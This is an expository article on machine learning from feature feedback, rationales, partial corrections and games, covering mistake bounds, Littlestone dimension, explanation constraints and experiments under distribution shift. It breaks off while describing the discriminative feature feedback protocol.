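# Learning from features, corrections and games instead of labels

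## What can a person tell a learning machine besides the right answer?

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from examples paired with the right answers. For example, to teach a program to tell horses from zebras in photographs, someone marks a few thousand pictures "horse" or "zebra". The program searches for a rule that reproduces those answers, and its makers hope the rule also works on new pictures. The right answer for an example is its *label*. The *teacher* is the person who gives the program feedback, or a mathematical model that stands in for that person. The *target* is the rule the program should learn, and the *hypothesis class* is the set of candidate rules it searches.

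A label carries little information, at most one bit when there are two animals to choose from, and it doesn't let a teacher explain why the animal is a zebra. Researchers have tried many other ways for people to teach machines. *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2021) surveys several, including demonstrations, preferences between two actions, corrections and critiques. People can also point out features, or reveal what they know through the moves they make in a game.

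### One animal, four signals

Suppose the program looks at a photograph of a brown horse and answers "zebra".

The teacher could supply the label, "horse". This corrects the answer for this picture, and every standard learning algorithm can use it. But the label doesn't identify what caused the mistake. The program may have relied on the mane or on the dry grass in the background, and it will need more labelled pictures to determine which.

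*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) describes a richer exchange about the same two animals. The learner supports its answer with an earlier picture of a zebra, and the teacher replies that the new animal is a horse and, unlike the earlier one, has no stripes. A *feature* is a property that an example has or lacks, and *feature feedback* is any feedback about which features matter. The version that uses an earlier picture for comparison is called *discriminative feature feedback*. From the many differences between the two photographs, the teacher has picked one that accounts for the difference in label. But the reply does not establish that everything with stripes is a zebra, since a horse may wear a striped rug, and it is useless to a program that cannot detect stripes.

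A person can also give a *partial correction*, which accepts an output or repairs one wrong part of it. For example, if a program sorts twelve photographs into two piles and the person moves one horse out of the zebra pile, the learner gets a label for the horse and perhaps a hint that this mistake bothered the person most. It learns nothing about the other eleven photographs, because the person may have seen other errors and left them. The learner gets all twelve labels at once only if the person accepts both piles as they are.

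In a *game with a purpose*, ordinary play produces useful data. For example, two players who cannot talk to each other see the same photograph and score if they type the same word. If both type "zebra", that is some evidence of what the animal is, and if both type "stripes", that is some evidence of what people notice about it. However, neither player has vouched for the word as a description, because both are playing for points and "animal" scores as well as "zebra".

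Researchers were already studying these kinds of feedback in 1988. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) studied learners that ask a teacher questions. In a membership query, the learner asks whether one item falls under the target concept. In an equivalence query, it proposes a whole hypothesis, and the teacher either confirms it or gives a counterexample. In Angluin's example, a learner tries to work out which poker hands beat which. It proposes that the first hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value, and the teacher answers with a pair of twos that loses to a pair of jacks. In *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, Littlestone (1988) credited Leslie Valiant with a mechanism by which a friendly teacher indicates the relevant attributes, which is feature feedback, though Littlestone didn't call it that.

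In an early document retrieval experiment, described in *Experiments with Query Acquisition and Use in Document Retrieval Systems* (1990), Croft and Das had 20 people describe what they wanted to read about in a computing journal, underline the important words, and add related words of their own. Using the words and their importance raised the share of relevant abstracts among the top ten by 30 per cent over a standard search. Twelve of the queries did better and eight did the same. The study was small, and 11 of the 20 people reported some difficulty in formulating their queries. The most telling result may be that only 35 per cent of the added words occurred in the relevant documents that the system used for feedback. A system that asked only for labels, marking which documents were relevant, would not have found the other words in those documents.

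### What counts as success

The *original learning problem* is the task on which the makers judge the program, whatever feedback they used in training. In the running example, the task is telling horses from zebras, even if the program trained only by watching people move photographs between piles. A program can become good at a related task, such as predicting which photograph a person will move or which word two players will agree on, and still be bad at telling the animals apart. A *guarantee* is a proved bound on how badly the learner can do under stated assumptions. This field commonly uses bounds on error, mistakes and regret.

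*Error* is the probability that the finished rule gives the wrong answer on a new example. The usual assumption is that training examples and new ones come independently from the same source, like draws from one enormous urn of photographs; statisticians abbreviate this to "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. Assume also that the problem is *realizable*, meaning that some rule in the class agrees with all the feedback. Then a short calculation shows how many labels are enough. Call a rule bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad rule agrees with one random labelled example with probability below 1 − ε, and with n independent ones with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). If the class H contains |H| rules, the chance that any bad rule survives all n examples is below |H|·e^(−εn). To push that chance under δ, it suffices to take

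n ≥ (1/ε) · (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

Suppose 20 yes-or-no features describe each animal, and the candidate rules have the form "zebra if the animal has at least one of the following features", with one rule for every possible list. That makes 2²⁰ rules, a little over a million. For an error of at most 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives 100 × (13.86 + 3.00), or 1,686 labels. With 40 features the class has about a trillion rules, but the number of labels less than doubles. The number of examples or rounds of feedback that a learner needs for a given error is its *sample complexity*, and log(size of the class)/ε is the figure for labels alone that other kinds of feedback have to beat. Dasgupta uses it as this baseline in *Towards a theory of interactive learning*.

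A *mistake bound* is the largest number of wrong answers a learner can give on any sequence of examples, however long. The learner sees animals one at a time, answers for each, and then finds out whether it was right. The animals can come in any order and don't have to be drawn at random. The bound holds for every sequence, but it doesn't show when the mistakes will happen. As Littlestone points out, the sequence might repeat one example any number of times before moving on to those the learner still gets wrong.

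*Regret* measures a learner's performance when no rule in the class is perfect, either because the teacher makes mistakes or because the class is too simple. It is the number of mistakes the learner makes beyond those of the best single rule in hindsight. If that rule would have made 100 mistakes and the learner made 160, the regret is 60. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero.

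### The fewest mistakes that labels allow

To find how good a mistake bound can be when the teacher gives only labels, Littlestone imagines a game against an opponent who picks the animals and can wait as long as possible to settle on the target. Suppose exactly one of four features marks a zebra: stripes, an upright mane, a tufted tail or a white belly. The opponent shows an animal with stripes and an upright mane but neither of the other features. If the learner answers "zebra", the opponent declares it a horse, which leaves the tail and the belly as possible targets. If the learner answers "horse", the opponent declares it a zebra, which leaves the stripes and the mane. The opponent then shows an animal with just one of the two remaining features and again declares the learner's answer wrong, so no learner can avoid making two mistakes.

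The opponent's plan is a tree. Each branching point holds an example, the two branches are its two possible labels, and every path from top to bottom must agree with at least one rule in the class. The *Littlestone dimension* of the class is the depth of the deepest complete tree of this kind, so no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer mistakes than that.

Littlestone also gave an algorithm that never makes more mistakes than the Littlestone dimension of its starting list of rules. It keeps a list of the rules consistent with all labels so far. When an example arrives, it splits the list by the label each rule would give, works out the Littlestone dimension of each part, and answers with the label of the part whose dimension is larger. Suppose the list has dimension d and the answer is wrong. The two parts cannot both have dimension d, because joining their trees under the new example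 would make a tree of depth d + 1 for the whole list. The part that remains, whose dimension is no larger than the other's, therefore has dimension at most d − 1, so each mistake lowers the dimension by at least one.

A simpler method, the halving algorithm, predicts what most of the surviving rules predict. Each mistake removes at least half of them, so it makes at most log₂|H| mistakes. This is often close to the best possible, but Littlestone constructs a class of nine rules on which halving can make three mistakes and the optimal algorithm never makes more than two.

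Two classes of the same size can have very different Littlestone dimensions. For the million lists of features above, the dimension is exactly 20. The opponent can show 20 animals, each with a different single feature, and contradict the learner every time, because every combination of answers fits some list. Another class also has 2²⁰ rules, but each rule labels only one exact combination of the 20 features "zebra", and its dimension is 1. The learner answers "horse" until it is wrong once, and then it knows the target.

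Rules that depend on one feature out of many are an intermediate case. If a single feature out of a million determines the right answer, the best algorithm that learns from labels alone makes 19 mistakes in the worst case. Littlestone's Winnow, a fast algorithm that multiplies and deletes weights on the features, makes at most 41. A teacher who named the feature at the first mistake would prevent the other 18. That helps, but algorithms that learn from labels alone already handle irrelevant features far better than one might guess.

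Mistake bounds can also be too demanding. Suppose the program measures how much of the coat is white and answers "zebra" above some cut-off. With 1,023 possible measurements and 1,024 cut-offs, the dimension is 10, as in a binary search. The dimension grows without limit as the scale gets finer, so a continuous scale has no mistake bound, because an opponent can keep choosing photographs closer to the true cut-off. Photographs drawn at random are not chosen this way, and cut-offs are among the easiest things to learn from them. Dasgupta and Luby (2017), in *Learning from partial correction*, note that a number of labels proportional to 1/ε is enough.

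Even for slightly richer rules, the exact number of mistakes was not known until this year. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) works it out for rules that label an example "zebra" if it falls between two cut-offs. The obvious learner waits for a first positive example and then runs a binary search for each end. For 50,847 of the scale sizes below 100,000, an opponent can force this learner to make one more mistake than the optimal learner's maximum. The optimal learner is optimal only in this worst-case sense, and it makes more mistakes on average than the obvious learner when the examples are random.

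The answers the optimal algorithm would give at any moment need not match any single rule in the class, which is a problem for anyone who wants to read a rule off the algorithm. *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning* (2026) shows that a learner that must always play a rule from the class, but may choose it at random, can keep its expected number of mistakes over T rounds to at most a constant times the Littlestone dimension times log T.

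If at most k labels are wrong, the best achievable number of mistakes is k plus a term of order √(kL) + L, where L is the Littlestone dimension. Bar Oz and colleagues compare their results with this bound. Whenever L is finite, the excess over k grows more slowly than k, so no-regret learning from labels is possible.

### From mistakes to error

A mistake bound limits how many mistakes a learner makes on a sequence of examples. It can be converted into what the maker of an animal classifier wants to know, which is the error rate on new photographs. Suppose the learner sees T random examples one at a time and can make at most M mistakes. Each example is new to the rule the learner holds at that moment, so it is a fair test of that rule. The expected errors of the T successive rules therefore add up to the expected number of mistakes, which is at most M. If one of those rules is picked at random,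 its expected error is at most M/T. *Exploiting Smoothness in Statistical Learning, Sequential Prediction, and Stochastic Optimization* (2014) describes several such conversions, of which this is the simplest. With at most 20 mistakes over 2,000 photographs, the expected error is at most 1 per cent.

That is an average, and a run of bad luck could spoil it. For a bound that holds with high probability, *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (2020) restates a theorem by Bousquet, Hanneke, Moran and Zhivotovskiy. Take a learner that changes its rule only after a mistake, and cycle it through the same n random examples until it completes a full pass without error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the final rule is at most

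2/(n − 2M) · (M ln 4 + ln(1/δ)).

The proof works because the final rule depends only on the examples the learner got wrong, of which there are at most M. Removing any of the others would not have changed the rule, so they can serve as a test set. For the million lists of features, with M = 20, the theorem requires 6,185 examples to reach 1 per cent error at 95 per cent confidence, several times the 1,686 given by the direct count. For the million single combinations, with M = 1, it requires 879. Using the mistake bound requires fewer examples than the direct count when the bound is much smaller than the logarithm of the number of rules in the class.

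Regret can also be used to bound a learner's expected penalty on new examples. *Online Learning* (2018), a survey, gives a formula for convex penalties of at most 1. After T rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of the learner's successive settings has an expected penalty of at most regret/T, plus the average penalty of the best fixed choice, plus √((2/T) ln(1/δ)). With 10,000 rounds, a regret of 200, a best average penalty of 0.03 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.074.

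### Feedback is not a random sample

These conversions and the earlier count of 1,686 labels all depend on random examples, but a person who reacts to what the program has just done does not supply a random sample. Dasgupta and Luby give two reasons for this in the case of partial correction. If the output contains an error, the feedback must concern an error, and if it contains several, the person picks one "in some arbitrary manner".

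The proof breaks because the factor (1 − ε)ⁿ relied on n independent chances to expose a bad rule. If the person always fixes the most glaring mistake in the pile, all the corrections may be of adult animals, and a rule that gets every zebra foal wrong may agree with hundreds of them. The corrections also don't reveal the error rate, since fifty of them might come from a hundred photographs or from a hundred thousand. And the sample shifts as the program learns, because its present rule determines which errors there are to correct, and those corrections shape its next rule.

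Mistake bounds partly solve this problem because they hold for every sequence, even one arranged by an uncooperative teacher. The M/T argument requires each new photograph to be chosen at random and the mistake bound to hold whatever the teacher says, but the teacher's remarks don't have to be random. A person can therefore choose which feature to point out, but if they also choose the photographs, the mistake bound no longer gives a bound on error.

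## How do learners use features that people point out?

A teacher can point out features in several ways. In the zebra example, they can give a *labelled feature*, which ties a property to a class ("stripes suggest a zebra"). They can mark a *rationale*, the part of one photograph that justifies its label, such as the striped flank. Or they can tell the learner what to ignore, such as the grass. Each kind of feedback adds a different term to the learner's *loss function*, the number that training makes as small as possible.

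Much of the research uses text, because a person can point out a word just by highlighting it.

### Words tied to a class

In *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria*, Druck, Mann and McCallum (2008) trained text classifiers with labelled words and no labelled documents. For example, to sort newsgroup messages into baseball and hockey, a person might label the word "puck" as "hockey". The program turns this label into an expectation that 90 per cent of messages containing "puck" are about hockey and 10 per cent are about baseball. The 90 per cent figure is a rule of thumb that the program uses for every labelled word.

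The program then collects the unlabelled messages that contain "puck". The current model gives each one a probability of being about hockey, and the average of these probabilities is the model's predicted proportion. The program compares the expected proportions p̂ with the predicted proportions p̃ using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of proportions are:

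KL(p̂ ‖ p̃) = Σ_y p̂(y | puck) · log( p̂(y | puck) / p̃(y | puck) ).

If the model predicts half hockey and half baseball, the penalty is 0.37. At 80 to 20 it is 0.04, and at 90 to 10 it is zero. The full loss adds up these penalties over all labelled words k, plus a penalty on the size of the model's weights θ:

loss = Σ_k KL(p̂_k ‖ p̃_k) + Σ_j θ_j² / 2σ².

Because of the penalty on the weights, the model also learns about words that nobody labelled. The word "goal" often occurs in the same messages as "puck", so the model can meet the expectation in those messages with a weight of 2 on "puck" alone or a weight of 1 on each word. The squares add up to 4 in the first case and 2 in the second, so training spreads the weight. The model learns that "goal" suggests hockey and can classify messages that mention goals but no pucks. When Druck and colleagues removed the unlabelled words from the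 model, its F1 score on this task (a score out of 1 that counts both missed cases and false alarms) fell from 0.915 to 0.853.

The results depend heavily on which words the person labels. In the most favourable test, a simulated expert who could see the true labels picked the 50 most informative words. On film reviews the model then scored 0.797, and a rival method needed 150 labelled reviews to match it. In a more realistic test, a clustering algorithm proposed 50 words and the simulated expert could only accept or reject them. On film reviews it accepted fewer than five, the score fell to 0.623, and the rival method needed only 20 labelled reviews to match it. On baseball and hockey the score fell much less, from 0.954 to 0.915, probably because sports have distinctive vocabularies that clustering can find, while opinions about films do not.

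Three real users went through 100 proposed words for each of three tasks. They labelled 96 per cent of the words on the simulated expert's list of relevant words, but only 62 per cent of the words they labelled were on that list. The resulting models were on average one percentage point more accurate than models trained on the same users' labels for 100 documents.

### Passages that justify a label

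A labelled word counts the same way in every document, which works better for "puck" than for "surprising", whose meaning depends more on context. A rationale is a passage highlighted as evidence for a label, and it applies only to the example it comes from. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) collected rationales for 1,800 film reviews in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. One of the three highlighted the passages that would persuade someone to see or avoid the film, about eight and a half per review.

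Their learner was a linear support vector machine, or SVM. It gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a review, and calls the review positive if the total is above zero. Write x_i for the words in review i, y_i for its label (+1 or −1) and w for the weights. An ordinary SVM aims for a score of at least 1 on the correct side:

y_i (w·x_i) ≥ 1 − ξ_i,

where ξ_i is the amount by which the review falls short. To use a rationale, the program deletes the highlighted passage, which leaves a *contrast example* v_ij. A positive review should look less positive without the words "the romance was enchanting", so the learner adds the constraint

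y_i (w·x_i − w·v_ij) ≥ μ(1 − ξ_ij)

and minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ_i + C_contrast Σ ξ_ij.

The constants C and C_contrast determine how heavily shortfalls are penalized. A review's score is a sum of word weights, so the scores of the two versions differ by the total weight of the words that were removed, apart from a scaling factor. The program records only whether a word occurs, so "the" and "was" cancel out if they occur elsewhere in the review. The constraint then requires "romance" and "enchanting" to have a combined weight of at least μ. It has the same mathematical form as the ordinary constraint, so standard SVM software can treat the contrasts as extra training examples.

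With 1,600 training reviews, rationales raised accuracy from 88.5 to 92.2 per cent, removing about a third of the errors. With rationales for only half the reviews, accuracy was 91.7 per cent. The improvement was statistically significant, but its exact size is uncertain because the test set had only 200 reviews and one researcher provided all the rationales.

An SVM trained only on the highlighted passages did worse than one trained on the reviews with those passages removed.

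People also disagreed about what to highlight. In a separate comparison, four annotators highlighted an average of between 5 and 11 passages per review, and two of them sometimes highlighted overlapping text to support opposite conclusions. One such passage began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". Contrast examples treat every highlight as equally good evidence. In *Modeling Annotators* (2008), Zaidan and Eisner instead modelled how a person who knows the true weights would choose what to highlight, then inferred the weights from the highlights. This method used the highlights more effectively than contrast examples did.

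### Inputs to ignore

Sometimes a teacher's most useful knowledge is that a pattern in the data is misleading. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, cite a hospital model that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were at lower risk. Asthma raises the risk, but the hospital had given those patients better care. More labels from the same hospital would have shown the same pattern and reinforced the mistake.

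Their method uses the *gradient* of the model's output with respect to an input, which measures how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. A person fills in a mask A, setting A_nd to 1 if input d should not matter for example n and to 0 otherwise. If y_nk is 1 for the correct class of example n and 0 for the others, and ŷ_nk is the probability that the model gives to class k, the loss is

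loss = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk )² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i².

The first term penalises wrong answers, the second penalises sensitivity to inputs that the person has ruled out, and the third keeps the weights small. Ross and colleagues did not reward sensitivity to the inputs that matter, because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be. When a model is confident, even an important input can have a gradient close to zero.

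The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square added to a corner of each image. In the training images the shade of the square revealed the digit, and in the test images it was random. Without feedback, a small neural network got 99.6 per cent right in training and 55 per cent in testing. With the squares masked, its test accuracy rose to about 96 per cent, the same as the network achieved on ordinary digits. This was an easy case, because the researchers had added the squares themselves and knew exactly where to put the mask.

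The strength of the penalty, λ₁, is hard to choose in practice. Normally one would pick the value that works best on held-out data, but if the held-out images contain the same misleading squares, this would favour a model that ignores the teacher. Ross and colleagues instead recommend a value that makes the first two terms about equally large.

The method can also reduce the number of examples a learner needs. In another test, either of two rules could perfectly sort a set of tiny coloured images. One was that the four corners had the same colour, and the other was that three pixels in the top row all had different colours. Masking everything except the corners cut the number of examples needed for 95 per cent accuracy from almost 10,000 to fewer than 100. Masking the corners, which forced the network to use the top row, lowered its accuracy until it had enough examples. Advice about what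 to ignore may therefore slow learning if the remaining rule is harder to learn.

If nobody knows what to mask, the program can find candidate inputs. It trains a model, masks the inputs with the largest gradients, trains another, and repeats. An expert then picks the model whose explanations look best. On the doctored digits, one repetition restored normal accuracy, although some later models used the squares again.

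### Correcting explanations during training

In *explanatory interactive learning*, the user gives this kind of feedback during training. The learner shows the user an example, its answer and the inputs that most affected the answer. If it correctly answers "horse" but the explanation highlights the grass, the user marks the grass as irrelevant. The learner can then continue training with the grass added to the mask, or with extra copies of the picture that have different grass and the same label. Teso and Kersting proposed a protocol of this kind in 2019.

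Users can also correct the direction in which a model's answer changes. *An Interactive Human-Machine Learning Interface for Collecting and Learning from Complex Annotations* (Erskine, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) presents an interface that shows examples as points on a plane. The user pauses training and draws an arrow from a point towards the region where the class should change. The loss rises if the model's probability for the original class does not fall along the arrow. The paper demonstrates the method on a toy problem with nine training points, without a user study.

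Results from people using such tools are less encouraging than Zaidan's. *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) combined experiments on people with simulations, again on sentiment classification. On average, letting users add and remove features interactively did not improve the models, and it risked making them worse on new data. The problem appeared across datasets, learning algorithms and training-set sizes. The likely cause is that users reacted to one mistake at a time, without seeing how a change would affect the model's other predictions. Zaidan's annotator, by contrast, justified the correct labels of whole reviews without reacting to the model's predictions.

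### Ten features out of ten thousand

To see how much a perfect teacher could help, suppose 10,000 yes-or-no features describe each animal and only ten of them matter. The rules have the form "zebra if at least one of these ten conditions holds", where each condition is the presence or absence of one feature.

The natural logarithm of the number of ways to choose ten features from 10,000 is 77.0, and choosing presence or absence for each adds 6.9. With labels alone, 100 × (83.9 + 3.0), or about 8,700, labels are enough for 1 per cent error with 95 per cent confidence. If a teacher names the ten features, only 2¹⁰ rules remain and 993 labels are enough.

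The teacher may not be able to list the ten features in advance, but can name one whenever a photograph brings it to mind. If each photograph brings to mind one of the ten at random, all equally likely, the teacher will need about 29 photographs on average to name them all. If one feature comes to mind in only one photograph in a thousand, that feature alone will take about a thousand photographs on average.

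Poulis and Dasgupta (2017), in *Learning with feature feedback*, proved a result of this kind that allows for vague and partly mistaken feedback. In their model, each document is a mixture of topics, and some topics predict a label. A person might label an article "politics" and highlight the word "filibuster". That word is too rare to be much use by itself, so the program credits the topics it belongs to. For each topic, the program keeps a separate count of the credit from documents with each label. Once a topic has enough credit and at least a fraction λ of it comes from documents with one label, the program assigns that label to the topic.

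This works if the highlights are not systematically misleading. When a highlight points to a predictive topic, the document must have the topic's true label with probability at least 2λ and any particular wrong label with probability at most λ/2. The person also must not systematically avoid any of the predictive topics. Under these conditions, if there are T topics and k labels, and P equally common topics are predictive, the number of documents needed is proportional to P · ln(Tk). With ten predictive topics, going from 1,000 topics to 10,000 increases that number by only about 30 per cent.

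Feature feedback also reduces computation, because a learner with highlights only needs to count. Poulis and Dasgupta show that, without highlights, even finding an assignment of labels to topics that could have produced the observed labels is NP-complete, so no known efficient algorithm solves every instance.

For linear classifiers they have a simpler method. A learner normally penalises all large weights equally, and theirs penalises the weights of features that the person has named c times less:

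(1/n) Σ_i ℓ(w·x_i, y_i) + λ ( Σ_named w_j²/c + Σ_other w_j² ).

Here ℓ is the penalty for a wrong or low-confidence answer, and λ sets the strength of the weight penalty. The effect is the same as multiplying the named features by √c and then training an ordinary SVM.

Their bound uses *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the rules in a class can match labels chosen by coin flips. A class that can fit random labels closely needs more data before its success on the training examples means much. If the person names exactly the relevant features, the complexity is at most

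‖w*‖ · √( ‖x_other‖²/c + ‖x_relevant‖² ) · √(2/n),

where w* is the target's weights and x is the longest example. If each feature is +1 when present and −1 when absent, then ‖x_relevant‖² is 10 and ‖x_other‖² is 9,990. Without feedback c is 1 and the square root in the middle is 100. With c = 999 it is about 4.5. The bound shrinks with √n, so reaching the same value takes 500 times fewer examples.

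That figure overstates what the teacher adds, because an ordinary SVM is a poor choice for this problem. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, studied learners whose predictions stay the same when the data is rotated, including most SVMs and standard neural networks. In the worst case, they need a number of labels proportional to the number of features, even if a single feature determines the answer. Logistic regression that penalises the absolute sizes of the weights, rather than their squares, needs a number of labels that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. In Ng's simulations, with one relevant feature among up to 1,000 and 100 training examples, this method stayed accurate, while the error with squared penalties approached 50 per cent. Compared with a good method that uses labels alone, the saving is probably closer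 to the factor of nine in the earlier count than to 500.

The saving can also shrink sharply if the teacher leaves out a relevant feature. Suppose all ten features have equal weight in the target and the teacher names only nine. With c = 999, the same calculation gives a saving of about 5 instead of 500, and no other value of c gets it above 8.5. But if the teacher names all ten and adds ten irrelevant ones, the saving is still about 330. With this method, it is far better to name too many features than too few. Druck's three users tended to name too many, though they used a different algorithm.

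### Explanations as constraints

Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023) developed a more general theory in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, which covers any explanation that can be written as a constraint on the model. For example, the constraint may require the gradient for the grass to be close to zero, or the gradient for the stripes to be larger than the gradient for the mane. A penalty φ(h, x) is zero if rule h satisfies the constraint on example x. The explanation shrinks the hypothesis class from H to H_τ, the set of rules in H whose average penalty on new examples is at most τ.

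The learner can't check the constraint on every possible example. It has n labelled examples and k examples with explanations, both drawn at random, and the explained ones don't need labels. It keeps the rules whose average penalty on the explained examples is at most τ, and picks the one with the fewest errors on the labelled examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ error of the best rule in H_(τ−ε) + 2R_n(H_(τ+ε)) + 2√( ln(4/δ) / 2n ).

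R_n is the Rademacher complexity, and ε allows for the fact that the learner has seen only k explanations:

ε = 2R_k(G) + √( ln(4/δ) / 2k ),

where G is the set of penalty functions for the rules in H. With 150 explanations and δ = 0.05, ε is at least 0.12, which is a lot if the penalties run from 0 to 1. With 10,000 explanations the second part of ε falls to 0.015.

A strict constraint leaves a smaller class, which lowers the second term of the bound. But if the explanation is wrong, or τ is too small, the constraint may exclude all the good rules and raise the first term, which more labels cannot lower.

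For linear rules, the gradient is the list of weights, so an explanation can state roughly which direction the weights point. Suppose the examples are spread evenly over a sphere in 10,000 dimensions and the explanation constrains the weights to within 0.1 radians, or about six degrees, of a reference direction. The upper bound on the complexity then falls by a factor of ten, and the number of labels needed to bring the bound down to a given value falls by a factor of a hundred. However, someone who knows the direction to within six degrees already knows most of what the learner was supposed to find out.

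The result for neural networks has a stricter condition. For a network with one hidden layer of m units and total output weight at most B, the new bound beats the standard one only if the network's gradient stays within 2B/(3m) of a reference network's gradient almost everywhere. With B = 10, that distance is 0.067 for 100 hidden units and 0.0067 for 1,000, so the theorem offers little for large networks.

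Even rough explanations can help. Pukdee and colleagues classified YouTube and Yelp comments using 150 explanations derived from a simple heuristic, such as treating "delicious" as a sign of a positive review. Their algorithm alternates between fitting the labels and moving towards a model that satisfies the constraint. In most settings, it was more accurate than both training on labels alone and penalising violations directly, as Ross and colleagues do. Both theory and experiments suggest that explanations help most when labels are scarce.

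### Reviews from somewhere else

All these bounds assume that new examples come from the same source as the training examples. Feature feedback could be more valuable when the sources differ, because a person may know which patterns will still hold. For example, "horrible" suggests a negative review whether the subject is a film or a restaurant, but an unpopular director's name suggests one only for films.

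Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues tested this in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift* (2021), using Zaidan's highlighted film reviews and two language models, BERT and ELECTRA. They trained the models on 1,200 reviews and tested them on other film reviews, product reviews, restaurant reviews and tweets. In the joint method, the model learns to predict both the label and the highlights. In the extract-first method, one part of the system learns to select the important words and another predicts the label from those words alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five training runs.

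| Test data | BERT, labels only | BERT, joint | BERT, extract first | ELECTRA, labels only | ELECTRA, joint | ELECTRA, extract first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews from the same source | 85.9 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 93.2 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 77.6 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 73.2 | 74.0 | 77.2 |
| Amazon product reviews | 78.1 | 83.5 | 92.3 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 84.2 |
| Yelp restaurant reviews | 86.8 | 85.7 | 91.6 | 79.0 | 84.6 | 94.7 |
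| Tweets | 70.6 | 73.2 | 68.6 | 67.5 | 72.5 | 66.7 |

The gains are largest on Amazon and Yelp. With the extract-first method, ELECTRA gained nothing on reviews from the original source but almost 16 points on Yelp. The same method did slightly worse than labels alone on tweets. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, since BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews varied between runs with a standard deviation of almost five points when it learned from labels alone. As in Zaidan's experiment, a minority of the rationales produced most of the gain. With the joint method, ELECTRA scored 84.5 per cent on Yelp when a quarter of the reviews had highlights and 84.6 per cent when all of them did.

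The results were quite different for natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Rationales made little difference to BERT with the joint method. ELECTRA got worse. Its F1 score on one outside test set fell from 86.5 to 81.9 with the joint method and to 77.1 with the extract-first method.

Katakkar and colleagues offer an explanation. In the film reviews, annotators had highlighted 21 per cent of the vocabulary at least once, and many of those words indicate the same label wherever they occur. In the inference data, they had highlighted 80 per cent. "Dog" may support "follows" in one pair of sentences and "contradicts" in the next, because the label depends on how the two sentences relate. The highlights may even have led models to treat shared words as evidence that one sentence follows from the other, because highlighted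 words overlapped more in those pairs. However, Katakkar and colleagues note that Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) did find gains on language inference when they used rationales to guide which words the model attends to.

BERT and ELECTRA are tiny by the standards of 2026, and the network that Ross and colleagues tested on digits had only two hidden layers, with 50 and 30 units. It is an open question whether the gains hold for today's large language and vision models. Katakkar and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt. Rationales added 19 points for an SVM on Yelp, but the version trained only on labels had scored just 55.7 per cent, barely better than guessing. A model that already classifies restaurant reviews well has much less to gain from someone highlighting "horrible". But a large model can still pick up a misleading pattern from the data used to adapt it to a task, and it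 may take a person to recognise that the pattern is misleading.

### Matching the explanation without following it

One objection to these methods is that a model could produce the explanation people want while computing its answer some other way. In the doctored digit images, for example, the grey squares in the training set come in exactly ten shades, one for each digit. A network's output could stay flat for small changes around each shade and jump somewhere in between. Gradients measure only the effect of small changes, so the gradient with respect to the square would be zero on every training image. The penalty would then be zero too, even though the square still determined the network's answer.

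The joint method has a similar gap. The model predicts the label and the highlights as separate outputs, and nothing in the loss forces the predicted label to depend on the words the model highlights. Pukdee and colleagues also cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues on common methods of attributing a model's answer to its inputs. Without further assumptions, these methods can be no better than random guessing at predicting how the model would behave if the inputs changed.

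Some experiments show milder versions of the problem. On the coloured images, Ross and colleagues found that the network mixed the permitted rule with the forbidden one over a wide range of penalty strengths. In a synthetic test by Pukdee and colleagues, models trained with a direct penalty often failed to satisfy the constraint on new examples.

One response is to use a model whose explanation is also its computation. A linear SVM's score is the sum of its word weights, so constraining those weights directly changes how it reaches its answer. The extract-first method is meant to do something similar in a neural network by hiding everything except the selected words from the part that predicts the label. But the part that selects the words receives the whole text, so its selection could reveal the label. Hiding the rest of the text also discards information, which may be why this method did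 so badly on language inference.

Another reply is to test the model's behaviour directly. Ross and colleagues randomised the grey squares in their test images, so a network that still relied on the squares would have failed. Their network did not fail, so the penalty worked in that case, even though a network could in principle have evaded it. This kind of test works only if someone knows which feature to vary and can vary it.

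The bound by Pukdee and colleagues holds as long as the constraint removes enough rules and leaves a good one, whether or not the explanation describes how the model works. So even a model that satisfies the constraint but not its intent has a low error rate on new examples from the same source. But in those examples the grey square still reveals the digit, so a network that depends on the square can satisfy the bound and fail as soon as the squares change.

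## How much can one distinguishing feature save?

If a model's whole rule is built from the features the teacher names, it can match an explanation only by following it. Discriminative feature feedback makes it possible to learn such a rule.

Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018), illustrated the protocol with a seahorse. Each round goes like this:

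1. A new example arrives, in this case the seahorse.
2. The learner predicts a label and cites an earlier example with that label. It answers "mammal" and cites a horse.
3. If the prediction is right, the teacher gives no feedback and the round ends.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the teacher gives the correct label and a feature that the new example has and the cited one lacks. The seahorse is a fish and, unlike the horse, it lives in water.

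The absence of a property, such as "no stripes", also counts as a feature. The learner gets at least one labelled example before the first round, so that it has something to cite.

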